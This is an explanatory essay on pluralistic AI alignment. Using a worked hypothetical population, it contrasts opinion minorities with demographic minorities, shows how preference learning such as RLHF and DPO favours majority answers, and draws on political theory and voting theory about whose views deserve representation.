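# Opinion minorities and demographic minorities in pluralistic AI alignment

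## Two ways of being in a minority

Alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act in keeping with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is a branch of this research that aims to make language models, the systems behind chatbots, serve people who disagree with one another. If developers adjust a model to one set of preferences, it will suit some users better than others, and researchers in this branch often describe their aim as protecting minorities.

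A demographic minority is a group of people who share a social attribute, such as race, age or sex, that most of the population doesn't have. An opinion minority is a group of people who share a view on a particular question that most of the population doesn't hold, whatever their social attributes. A person can be in the opinion minority on one question and not on the next, while her membership in a demographic minority stays much the same.

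A hypothetical population shows how an opinion minority can differ from a demographic minority. Of its 1,000 people, 200 belong to group A and 800 to group B, which could be two age bands or two ethnic groups. Everyone answers the same question by choosing X or Y.

| | Hold view X | Hold view Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Group B | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Everyone | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

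Group A is the demographic minority, with 20% of the population. The 370 people who hold X are the opinion minority. Only 130 people are in both. About 65% of the people who hold X (240 of 370) are outside A, but an observer could easily take X for "the view of group A" because it is the group's modal view, meaning its most common answer. When a question has three or more options, a modal view need not be the answer of most members. The 70 members of A who hold Y are within-group dissenters, people who do not share their group's modal view. They belong to the demographic minority but agree with most of the population. Group B has 240 dissenters, who belong to the demographic majority but hold the minority opinion.

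Now suppose that a chatbot always answers Y. It contradicts 65% of group A and 30% of group B, so members of A are more than twice as likely to find their view missing. But most of the people whose view is missing are in B. Which of these facts one starts from determines whether the chatbot seems to have a problem with group A or with view X, and the two problems need different fixes.

### Why training on preferences favours the more common answer

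A standard training method produces something close to the chatbot that always answers Y. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Developers then train it on people's judgments of which outputs are better, which is called preference learning. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out in three steps.

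1. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers.
2. The model produces pairs of answers to the same prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. Asked to suggest a drink, it might offer coffee in one answer and tea in the other. From many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, which predicts the labellers' judgments as a score for each answer.
3. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first step.

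The second step normally relates comparisons to scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by paired comparison. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and moves closer to 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens.

A single reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot represent one labeller liking coffee and another liking tea. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) showed in *MaxMin-RLHF* that if the labellers come from several sub-populations, the fitted model reproduces the average of their preferences, with each sub-population weighted by its share of the feedback. In the invented population, assuming that everyone gives feedback equally often, the average support for X is 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 30% = 37%. The average would also be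 37% if both groups split 37 to 63, or if all 370 holders of X were in group B. The reward model therefore reflects only how common each answer is overall, not how support is divided between the groups.

The next step removes most of the minority view as well. With 37% support for X and 63% for Y, the Bradley–Terry formula scores Y about 0.53 higher. If training only raises the expected score, the best policy is to return Y every time, however small the majority, since every X lowers the average. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a 51–49 split, where a reward model that captures the split perfectly still leads to a language model that only gives the majority's answer. They call the extreme outcome preference collapse. A later theory paper, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), restates the result as a theorem and adds that collapse falls hardest on groups that are scarce in the preference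 data, but the theorem itself concerns only answers, not groups. Whether a social group loses more than others depends on how its members' views are spread. In the invented population, group A has the larger proportion of members whose views go unrepresented, though group B has more such people in total.

In practice developers do include the penalty for drifting, which might be expected to soften the effect. It does so only slightly. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, multiplied by a weight β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that when a population splits over two answers, the best policy under this objective is

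probability of an answer ∝ (the starting model's probability of it) × (the share of people who prefer it)^(1/β).

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the population's shares to a power between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1, an 80–20 split becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. For the 630 holders of Y and the 370 holders of X, the same β gives odds of (630/370)¹⁰, or about 205 to 1, in favour of Y if the starting model leans neither way, so the trained model gives Y 99.5% of the time. With β at 0.01, it almost never gives X. The same result holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

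These statements describe the optimum that training aims at, and real training runs may stop short of it. Xiao and colleagues reply that stopping early does not change the target. They add that the penalty carries over the starting model's leanings, so the distortion would remain even if the reward model represented human preferences exactly, and better data collection alone would not remove it.

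Experiments with simulated labellers are consistent with the theory. Chakraborty and colleagues built a set of preferences over film reviews in which 80% of users wanted positive sentiment and 20% wanted brevity, then used it to train GPT-2, a small language model, with standard RLHF. The resulting reviews were highly positive but no shorter than if nobody had wanted brevity. A second experiment used a larger model, with GPT-4 simulating users from two groups with different preferences, in varying ratios. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted the choices of the group that would later be the minority 70.4% of the time. Accuracy for that group fell to 48.8% at two to one, slightly worse than guessing, and to 42% at ten to one. Accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6% over the same range.

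*MaxMin-RLHF* also shows how easily one kind of minority can be substituted for the other. Its argument starts from race, ethnicity, age and gender as sources of differing preferences, but the minorities in its experiments are opinion minorities. The 20% who like short reviews are not assigned a race or age. The proposed method also groups users by the preferences they express, without using demographic information.

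One argument for letting the majority count for more than its share is that labellers make mistakes and choose carelessly. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and much of this disagreement is thought to be random. If so, exaggerating the majority cancels individual errors, as a vote does. The argument fails where the disagreement is real. A 63–37 split doesn't show whether 37% of people hold another view or many people were clicking at random, and standard preference learning treats both cases alike. Slocum and colleagues propose a variant with a separate setting for diversity, which in theory can return answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. They got the best results from a setting between the standard one and full proportionality, because quality fell as diversity rose. Xiao and colleagues' correction brought two models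 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, by a measure they devised. Both methods adjust the shares of answers and require no information about which group anyone belongs to.

### Three forms of pluralism

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) concedes that developers could in principle gather and combine feedback in ways that keep disagreement visible, but argues that commercial pressure discourages this, because products that must be consistent and easy to use favour a single coherent pattern of response. Saying what a model should do instead requires a definition of success. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) offered three in *Position*, which laid out a programme for the field. Wu and Bodhwani's October 2026 literature survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, keeps the three and illustrates them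 with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

The first form is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. Asked about car-free streets, it would present the arguments for a broad expansion, an expansion with exemptions, and leaving access as it is. Asked the invented population's question, it would explain both X and Y. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. This definition doesn't specify how many people make a significant swath, and a low threshold risks false balance, in which a poorly supported view appears equal to a well supported one. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure both coverage,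 which is the proportion of the views people hold that appear in the answer, and validity, which is the proportion of the views in the answer that people hold. A model that lists opinions indiscriminately scores well on coverage but badly on validity.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to follow a stated perspective faithfully. For example, a model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should reason about car-free streets from that priority. Sorensen and colleagues' examples of what one may steer by include both social groups, such as people who share a culture, and views, such as schools of political or philosophical thought and particular values. It is clear what a model should do when told to argue for X, but not when told to answer as a member of group A, because 130 of A's members hold X and 70 do not. A model that always answers X for group A gives the modal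 view and misrepresents the 70 dissenters. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people within a group may disagree, and they warn that steering by broad attributes invites flattening, which means showing a group's members as more alike in their views than they are. One common way of steering is demographic conditioning, which means giving a model a person's or group's social attributes so that it answers or judges as they would.

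Under the third form, distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. For the 1,000 people, that means X in 37% of responses and Y in 63%. Preference learning violates this form more plainly than the others. One drawback, which Sorensen and colleagues point out themselves, is that a common opinion appears often even if it is harmful. Another is that someone has to choose the population, and there is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users in many countries.

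A model can match the population as a whole without matching any group in it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one 80% in favour of an option and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two figures. The model gets the overall distribution exactly right and both groups badly wrong. A less drastic version is possible in the invented population. If a model attributes X to 30% of group A (60 people) and 38.75% of group B (310 people), the total is still 370, which is correct, but the model gives Y as the most common view in group A when it is actually X.

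### A minority that no breakdown reveals

The example just given is a reason to check results group by group. However, these checks cannot pick out a minority that is spread evenly across the groups. Suppose that, on a second question, 5% of each group hold view Z (10 people in A and 40 in B), and that the figure is also 5% among men and women, among old and young, and within every other category the survey records. The overall count shows that 50 people hold Z. Every demographic breakdown repeats the same 5%, so knowing someone's attributes does not improve a guess about whether she holds Z.

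An audit by group would not protect them either. A model that never produces Z is wrong by five percentage points for both A and B, so it treats the groups equally and its error for the worst-served group is small. Wu and Bodhwani give a related example of a subgroup whose members choose three answers in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% misplaces only a tenth of the total, which is a modest error by the usual measure, but it omits a view that one member in ten holds. They recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance.

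The three forms of pluralism treat Z very differently. An Overton-pluralistic model includes Z if its designers set the threshold at 3% support, but not if they set it at 10%. A distributionally pluralistic model produces Z once in twenty responses. A steerable model can argue for Z if a user names it, but telling the model to speak as a member of A, or of any other social group, will not lead it to Z. Standard preference learning nearly eliminates Z. If the other 95% of people agree on one rival answer and the starting model favors neither, Z appears about once in six trillion responses under Slocum and colleagues' formula with β at 0.1.

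To identify the people who hold view Z, a researcher has to start from what they say. If they also agree with one another on other questions, they form an opinion cluster, a set of people grouped by how similar their votes, ratings or answers are, not by their social attributes. If they agree only on Z, they are still an opinion minority on that one question.

### Attributes that are partly views

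The groups discussed so far can be described without mentioning opinions, but many of the groups in researchers' datasets cannot. Wu and Bodhwani's inventory of resources shows how common it is to mix demographic traits with opinions. OpinionQA, a benchmark made from American opinion polls, covers 60 groups defined by age, gender, race and education, but also by party and ideology. SubPOP, a later dataset from similar polls, has 22 subpopulations defined by attributes that include religion, party and ideology. In SPICA, a set of preference judgments about chatbot responses, all four groups are of this mixed kind: Democrats and Republicans, each divided by whether they regularly take part in religious services.

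Surveys record ideology and age in the same way, but ideology is a summary of a person's views. A 34-year-old conservative who changed every political opinion she has could hardly remain a conservative, though she would still be 34. Party and religion are harder to classify. They are social attributes, because people inherit them from their families, vote or worship alongside others, and suffer or benefit from how outsiders see them. But a party has a programme and most religions have a creed, and many members belong partly because they agree with it.

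Suppose that A in the invented population stood for people who call themselves conservative, and that the question was about taxes. The gap between 65% support for X in A and 30% in B would then partly reflect how the groups were drawn, since people who favour X are more likely to call themselves conservative. If A stood for people over 65, the same gap would be a finding about age. A study that pools all such attributes and reports that "group membership" predicts opinion may partly be reporting that opinions predict other opinions. A method that serves Republicans who attend church may also protect an opinion minority, even though its designers call its categories demographic. The distinction between the two kinds of minority is sharp for race, age and sex, but results for party, ideology and religion need checking against these more strictly social attributes before they count as evidence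 about demographic groups.

### Whose preferences count

Wu and Bodhwani classify research on pluralistic alignment by which of the three forms a work pursues and by whose judgments decide whether it succeeds. This second reference group can be an aggregate population, a country or region, or a subgroup defined by "one or more social or demographic attributes". Their main table crosses the three forms with the three kinds of reference group. Of the 70 works in their collection, 29 qualify for the table. Some pursue several aims and appear more than once, so the table has 38 entries, with 7 for aggregate populations, 17 for countries and regions, and 14 for subgroups.

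The coding rules keep clusters inferred from preferences, groups defined by a method, value profiles, online communities and individuals out of the table, unless the work also tests its results against one of the three accepted references. Most work on inferred groups is therefore among the 41 works outside the table, five of which are excluded specifically because they model a hidden structure of preferences instead of a named population. Wu and Bodhwani say that excluding a work is not a judgment of its importance. Their caution is fair, because a component that predicts people's choices well may not correspond to any stable value or community, and it may disappear when researchers draw a new sample or ask new questions. A census category at least refers to people whom researchers can find and count. Wu and Bodhwani also grant that demographic attributes can be weak proxies for what an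 individual prefers. Only one person did the coding, so the exact counts could shift a little.

Under these rules, an opinion minority has no place of its own in the classification. The 370 people who hold X enter the aggregate column as a percentage to match. The 130 of them in group A also enter the subgroup column, as the majority of A. The 240 in group B count there only as the amount by which B falls short of unanimity, and a method can satisfy the steerable row of that column without representing them. DVMap, which Wu and Bodhwani place there, trains only on demographic groups whose members largely agree. All four entries for Overton pluralism, the form most directly concerned with views, use an aggregate population. Wu and Bodhwani found no qualifying work that examines which views the members of a particular subgroup consider reasonable, and they propose a benchmark that would.

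## The case for protecting demographic groups

Researchers have good reasons to sort people by social group. Political theorists worked out most of those reasons before language models existed, when they were asking who should sit in a parliament. Anne Phillips (1994), in *Dealing with difference*, framed that question as a choice between a politics of ideas and a politics of presence.

### Ideas and presence

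Under a politics of ideas, a parliament represents people fairly if it reflects their opinions in proportion to how many hold them. Phillips's example in *Democracy and the Representation of Difference and The Politics of Presence* (2000) is John Stuart Mill, who complained in 1861 that elections gave minority opinions too little room. He backed a scheme that would let people vote for candidates in any part of the country, so that those who agreed but lived far apart could still elect someone. Mill wanted to protect opinion minorities, and Phillips points out that he had no interest in whether the winners came from different occupations or social strata.

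A politics of presence adds that a parliament must include members of the social groups that politics has kept out, roughly in proportion to their numbers. Phillips argues that it matters who representatives are because most voters want them to use their judgment as well as carry out the programme voters approved, and judgment depends on what a person has lived through. If nearly all representatives are men, or come from one ethnic group, their common experience will skew every decision that the programme left open.

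She adds that when a group has a history of subordination, leaving its members out also makes policy paternalistic, because other people decide what is good for them. She finds it plausible that a well-informed agricultural expert could represent farmers, but much less plausible that a male expert on gender could represent women's perspectives. Although an outsider can study a group's interests, a perspective in her sense belongs to someone looking from a particular position.

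A chatbot is in a similar position to the representative who has to use judgment, because users constantly ask things its developers never considered. If developers knew every question and every answer worth offering in advance, they could poll the public on each question, and it would not matter who responded as long as the counts were right. In practice, somebody has to draw up the list of answers, and respondents cannot vote for a concern that nobody has listed.

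Jane Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, calls interests "uncrystallized" when people have not yet fully articulated them. Suppose that many of the 200 members of group A in the invented population would prefer a third option, W, but the survey offers only X and Y. It still records 130 for X and 70 for Y. A model could match those figures exactly, and so satisfy a politics of ideas, without ever mentioning W, and recounting the answers would not reveal the omission. Someone who lives with the problem that W would solve might well suggest it if she is there when the others choose the options.

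Mansbridge limits the argument mainly to what she calls deliberation, in which democracies work out which policies are good and for whom. They also have to add up conflicting interests, which she calls aggregation, but this rarely requires representatives who resemble the people they serve. If a right-handed politician will lose her seat for neglecting left-handers, she will vote as they wish. Deliberation is more open-ended, and people with first-hand experience have an advantage in it. Preference learning is a form of aggregation, because labellers choose between answers that somebody else produced. Mansbridge's reasoning therefore gives less support to recruiting group members as labellers than to including them when developers choose the questions and decide what counts as harm.

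### Past exclusion and the choice of groups

Everyone belongs to many groups, and critics of group representation have long asked whether left-handers and redheads should have seats too. Mansbridge answers with three questions. Does the existing process give the group fewer representatives than chance would? Do its members consider themselves able to represent themselves? Have dominant groups ever deliberately made that difficult or illegal? If all three answers are yes, the group has a strong claim, because the forces that once let one part of society bar another from voting probably still operate informally. She extends the test to gay and lesbian people, against whom discrimination was so pervasive that no law was needed to keep them out of politics.

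Phillips reaches a similar position by asking where structures of power have turned a characteristic into a source of disadvantage. In Northern Ireland, the division between nationalists and unionists coincides with the one between Catholics and Protestants, so a fair settlement has to consider religion. In the rest of the United Kingdom, most people don't know their politicians' religion and have little reason to ask. She gives priority to gender, ethnicity and race, and admits that stopping there is partly pragmatic. She is most troubled by class, and doesn't think her own treatment of it is adequate.

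Demographic minorities have a historical claim to protection that opinion minorities often lack. People who hold a rare view may simply have failed to persuade others, and a society owes nothing special to a view because it is unpopular. That reasoning does not apply to a group that the law kept from voting. The claim is also temporary, at least in principle, since Mansbridge expects special measures for representation to become unnecessary once the barriers are gone. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* she repeats that the effort a movement spends on such representation should vary with the need.

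Demographic groups are usually excluded from AI training data because of who signs up to label it. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on ageing can differ from those of crowd workers, the people paid to label data online. Most crowd workers are younger, so if developers settle each label by majority vote, older adults' views disappear from the labels, even for texts about old age.

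### The people a text targets

A further argument is that when a text may insult a particular group, its members have a better claim than a random sample of the public to decide whether it is offensive. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that the targeted people would suffer the harm and usually have the most relevant experience of it. But they may be a small fraction of the labellers. In the dataset that Fleisig and colleagues used, five people rated each text, so a lone member of the targeted group could be outvoted four to one.

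Their system had two parts. One identified the groups a text might harm. The other predicted how offensive each labeller would find the text, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), using the labeller's demographic attributes and answers to a short survey about life online. Together they estimated how members of the targeted group would rate the text, so that moderators could re-examine texts where the estimate differed from the majority's judgment.

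A baseline that used only the text predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.88 points. Adding attributes and survey answers reduced the error to 0.69. For members of the targeted group, the error in predicting their average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. Naming the targeted groups was harder. In a check of 100 texts, the system's list was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

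Fleisig and colleagues also tried each piece of information about the labellers separately, partly because questions about matters such as sexual orientation intrude on privacy. The most useful single item was the labeller's opinion on whether toxic posts were a problem, which gave an error of 0.87. Race came next, at 0.88. Neither improved much on the text alone, and gender by itself did worse, at 1.0. But combining race, that opinion and the types of social media a person used reduced the error to 0.79, the same as with the full set of demographic attributes. The argument from targeting needs demographic categories to establish whose judgment should count, but those categories are not necessarily the best way to predict that judgment.

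The models behind these figures, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were already small and old in 2023, and the error rates are now mainly of historical interest. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) still attributes differing labels to people's sociodemographic backgrounds, but it groups labellers into opinion clusters by how much they agree. In other later work, researchers have kept the demographic groups and studied the effects of training a language model on each group's ratings.

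### Whose ratings a model learns from

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through an online service. Each participant read five prompts on gender-related subjects, each with a model's response, and rated the responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings in total. The model had no safety filtering, so that participants would see some bad responses.

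In the second stage, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from each side of three comparisons and used DPO to train a separate model on each side's ratings. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, then scored the models' outputs.

| Comparison | How participants rated the same responses | How the trained models differed |
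|---|---|---|
| Men and women | Men found them 18% less toxic | Training on women's ratings gave less toxic output, by 3.4 percentage points |
| Black and White participants | Black participants found them 44% more emotionally aware | Training on White participants' ratings gave more emotionally aware output, by 4.7 points |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware | Training on liberals' ratings gave more emotionally aware output, by 5.0 points |

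The rating gaps come from a regression that holds the other recorded attributes constant, including age and country. Such regressions normally estimate odds, so "18% less toxic" probably describes the odds of a higher toxicity rating rather than a difference in average scores. The paper's abstract gives the figure for conservatives as 27.9%, which is the result for sensitivity in the body of the paper. The differences between the trained models were statistically significant and limited to the quality each was trained on. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for instance, made no measurable difference to emotional awareness.

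So it does matter whose ratings a developer collects, and the case for protecting demographic groups depends on that. The results don't show that one group's ratings make a better model. Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the original responses, so their ratings gave less reason to change the model. GPT-4o-mini, not the groups themselves, scored the trained models. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but Black participants might have judged the output differently.

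The comparisons by gender and ethnicity both found an effect, though a smaller one than the comparison between conservatives and liberals, which produced the largest gap between trained models. That comparison divides people by their views, so it provides little evidence about demographic groups.

Ali and colleagues found a larger effect in another experiment, which used no demographic attributes. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 15.8 for training on the majority vote for each response. The difference of 8.4 points is more than twice the gap between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on the average rating reduced toxicity by 22.9 points, almost as much as training on every rating. They conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information, and developers can preserve it without knowing the raters' groups.

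### Groups that an auditor can count

Developers can also check the protection of demographic groups more easily than the protection of views. If group A makes up 20% of the population, a panel of 100 labellers should include about 20 of its members. If it includes eight, anyone with the panel's records and a census can see the shortfall, whatever the panel is rating. A shortage of people who hold view X is visible only if someone has asked both the panel and a representative sample of the public about X.

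Ali and colleagues recommend periodic audits of which demographic groups dominate the training data. Their own study illustrates why such audits are practical. Their panel, which was meant to be balanced, had too few conservatives, gender minorities and older adults, and they could report this because they had recorded those attributes. They could not have reported a similar shortage for a view they had not asked about. Opinion clusters are even harder to audit, because they can change with the questions asked, and a developer who dislikes the result can choose another method of sorting people.

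But counting people by group is difficult, and it works worst for some of the people with the strongest claim to protection. Phillips notes that ethnic categories are harder to use than gender because membership is less clear and the categories keep dividing. "Black", in the British usage she discusses, splits into Asian and Afro-Caribbean, and Asian into Indian, Bangladeshi and Pakistani. Fleisig and colleagues add that detailed records can make labellers identifiable, and that members of a persecuted group may be unable to declare themselves safely.

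Knowing how many representatives a group has also leaves it largely unclear what they are entitled to do on its behalf. In the 1997 British election, the proportion of women in parliament rose from just over 9% to just over 18%, mainly because the Labour Party had taken measures to select more women. Anyone could verify the increase. The Labour government then ended special benefits for single parents, and Phillips asks what right the new members would have had to oppose this as women, when voters had elected them as Labour candidates.

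### The charge of essentialism

Critics object that group representation assumes all members of a group share a viewpoint. Mansbridge, who supports group representation, considers this its greatest drawback. She calls the assumption essentialism, the belief that a group's members have an essential identity in common that nobody else can have. It conceals divisions inside the group and lets the concerns of the better-placed members be treated as everyone's. She notes that feminist appeals to sisterhood mostly reflected the concerns of White middle-class women.

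Data on raters support the critics' factual claims. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each of their six groups using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ran from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. No group came close to having a single view of what is toxic, though a group's average can still differ from the population's even if the attribute is only a weak guide to any one person's opinion.

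Phillips replies that people who refuse to speak of groups lose the means to describe inequality. If employers or voters disadvantage women because they are women, pointing this out requires using the category, which does not imply that women think alike. She then distinguishes representing a group from representing its members. New Zealand's Māori seats represent a group, since voters on a separate Māori roll elect people to speak for them. Those representatives are accountable to the group, but the arrangement can confine them to its affairs. A party that puts more women on its lists increases the representation of a group's members. The women it elects answer to all their voters and may disagree with one another about everything. Phillips prefers this looser form, which assumes only that experience as a woman has some effect on judgment. Its weakness, which the Labour members faced in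 1997, is that nothing obliges the representatives to speak for women.

Mansbridge's remedy is to have several representatives from each group. She argues that Congress represented African Americans better with both William Gray III, who did not support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and George Crockett, who condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa, than it would have with either man alone. In the invented population, a single representative drawn at random from group A has a 65% chance of holding X, which would leave the 70 dissenters with no representative who shares their view. If ten are drawn this way, the chance that at least one holds Y is about 99%.

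Phillips returned to the objection in *The politics of presence revisited* (2023), an interview with the democratic theorist Hans Asenbaum. She conceded that her early work treated identities as too stable and said too little about how race, gender and other attributes combine. But she still thinks that "the risks of essentialism are overplayed". In her account, Black Lives Matter claims that police departments and courts treat Black people differently, not that Black people are essentially different, and it has to use racial categories to make that claim. She also repeated that ideas and presence are "not exclusive alternatives". Her position is therefore compatible with that of Nash (1997), who argued in *A "Politics of Ideas" and Women's Citizenship* that changing a society's political ideas matters at least as much for women as seating more of them in its institutions.

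This reply seems to answer the objection well, as critics usually put it. Reserving places for members of A does not require predicting what they will say, and it works better if they disagree.

### When a model stands in for the group

Phillips defends the presence of people, but developers often want a cheaper substitute, such as a model that predicts what members of a group would say and speaks or judges for them. Part of her reply still holds. For example, an auditor who checks whether a chatbot insults Muslims more often than Christians needs those categories, but doesn't have to assume that all Muslims share an opinion.

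The distinction between a group and its members is harder to preserve. Ten copies of a model that always gives A's modal view will all answer X, whereas ten people from A would disagree with one another. Developers could instead have the model answer X 65% of the time and Y 35%, but they would need to survey A to learn those proportions, and the model would then add little to what they had learned from the survey. Fleisig and colleagues partly kept the members distinct by predicting each labeller's rating separately, which reduced the error in estimates of disagreement within a targeted group from 1.69 to 1.22. However, accuracy varied between groups of labellers. On a scale spanning only four points, the average error was below 0.66 points for nonbinary and Native American labellers, but above 1.24 for transgender labellers.

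A stand-in is weakest where Phillips and Mansbridge think presence matters most. A model fitted to past ratings predicts reactions to things somebody has already asked about, so its training data contain no evidence that members of A want W. A capable language model might well propose W among a dozen other ideas, but developers would still have to ask people in A which ideas mattered. Mansbridge allows that outsiders can learn much of a group's perspective through reading and conversation, and training on text provides roughly that at best. She thinks this often falls short when interests are uncrystallized or the group has reason to distrust those who speak for it.

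The members of A also never consented to the model's role as their stand-in, and they cannot take that role away. Women politicians, by contrast, have sometimes refused to act as spokeswomen for their sex, and voters can remove a representative who serves them badly. In the 2023 interview, Phillips stressed that representatives owe something to the people who trusted them with the role. Of her two arrangements, the stand-in is closer to group representation, since it speaks only as a member of A, but it lacks the accountability that is the main advantage of group representation.

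Fleisig and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that predicting a group's opinions can make the group look like a monolith, and that such modelling is "no substitute for adequate representation" when developers collect data. They recommend using the predictions to find texts for which a developer should collect more ratings from a community or let its members decide. The members can then correct a wrong prediction, which they could not do if the prediction replaced them.

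## The case for protecting minority views

People can also go unheard because of their opinions, whichever social groups they belong to. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that if one person disagreed with everyone else alive, humanity would have no more right to silence that person than the person would have to silence humanity. Mill thought suppressing an opinion with the public's approval was at least as harmful as suppressing it against the public's wishes.

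His reasons mostly concern the audience. If the rare opinion is right, silencing it denies everyone else the chance to correct a mistake. If it is wrong, they lose the better understanding of their own view that comes from defending it. Often each side has part of the truth, and the rare opinion supplies what the common one lacks. Because the argument rests on what listeners gain, it avoids the objection that a society owes nothing special to a view just because it is unpopular.

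Mill was writing about coercion, and a chatbot that always answers Y coerces nobody. The 370 people in the invented population who hold X can still say so. But a view can fail to reach listeners even when nobody censors it. If most people take their questions to a few models, and training has left those models giving only the more common answer, users will seldom hear X from them. How much this matters depends on how often users hear X elsewhere.

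Phillips illustrates a politics of ideas with Mill's complaint about elections in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). That complaint depends on numbers, since Mill held that a minority of voters should have a minority of the seats, just as a majority should have a majority. *On Liberty* protects even a single dissenter, but only from being silenced. The voting plan Mill backed, devised by the lawyer Thomas Hare, guarantees a seat only to groups with enough voters to fill one.

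### What averaging erases

The mathematics of preference learning gives a more technical reason to start from views. A reward model learns from records of which answers people preferred, and those records need not contain anything else about those people. If every labeller's age and ethnicity changed but their opinions stayed the same, the reward model would not change. On this argument, developers must protect preferences because those are what training erases.

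The invented population shows how much the choice of groups matters. A single reward model fitted to everyone's feedback predicts 37% support for X, regardless of which user is asking.

| People | Actual support for X | Error of the single reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 65% | 28 points |
| Group B | 30% | 7 points |
| Holders of X | 100% | 63 points |
| Holders of Y | 0% | 37 points |

An auditor who compares A with B finds a moderate problem in A and almost none in B. If the auditor sorts people by opinion instead, they find a much larger error, and most of the people it affects worst are in B.

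Chakraborty and colleagues proved a general result of this kind. The distance between the fitted reward model and the one that would suit a particular group is at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D,

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is a constant that limits the size of the numbers describing each answer. Social attributes do not appear in the formula. For two groups with equally distinctive preferences, the bound is about 1.5 times as large for one with 5% of the feedback, like the holders of Z, as for one with 37%.

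The table makes the case for opinion groups look stronger than it is, because it groups people by the same answer that the reward model is meant to predict, and no other grouping could produce larger errors. It also covers only one question. Someone who is outvoted on X but gets her way on most other questions has a weaker complaint than someone who is outvoted every time, so researchers usually look for clusters of people who agree across many questions.

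### Justified representation

Voting theorists have defined precisely when a minority view is entitled to representation. In *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) studied elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates and the winners fill a committee of fixed size. The candidates could also be statements that a chatbot might include in an answer.

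When n voters fill k places on a committee, any n/k or more voters who approve of the same candidate form a cohesive group. A committee provides justified representation if every cohesive group contains at least one voter who approves of somebody on the committee. The threshold is n/k because dividing k places equally among n voters gives one place to every n/k voters. It is called the Hare quota, after Thomas Hare, whose electoral plan Mill supported.

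Suppose a chatbot will answer the question about X and Y with ten short statements, and all 1,000 people have marked the ones they agree with. The 630 holders of Y approve the same ten statements, and the 370 holders of X approve ten others. If the chatbot uses the statements with the most approvals, all ten will be for Y. Aziz and colleagues point out that even 51% of voters can take every seat this way. Justified representation rules this out because the 370 holders of X exceed the threshold of 1,000/10 = 100 people.

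The 50 people who hold Z on the second question have no such claim when there are ten places. With 20 places, the threshold falls to 50, and they are entitled to representation if they all approve a statement for Z. Justified representation replaces the vague "significant swaths" in Sorensen and colleagues' definition with an exact threshold, but that threshold depends on the number of places, k, which someone still has to choose.

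This approach lets people who share a view combine their numbers across social groups. With five places the threshold is 200, so the 130 holders of X in group A would fall short alone, but with the 240 in group B they total 370. The 70 dissenters in A count towards Y's support, so nobody has to be represented by a view she rejects just because others in her group hold it.

The rule requires only one satisfied member per group, but it also applies to every part of a group. If 100 holders of X approved none of the statements in a ten-statement answer, they would be a cohesive group themselves and the answer would break the rule, so at most 99 of the 370 can be left without a statement they approve. Aziz and colleagues also define a stricter version, extended justified representation, under which a group large enough for several places can claim several if its members agree on enough candidates.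 They proved that both versions are satisfied by proportional approval voting, which the Danish polymath Thorvald Thiele devised in the 19th century. For each voter, this method counts the first approved statement in a set as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, then selects the set with the highest total across all voters. For the invented population, it selects six statements for Y and four for X.

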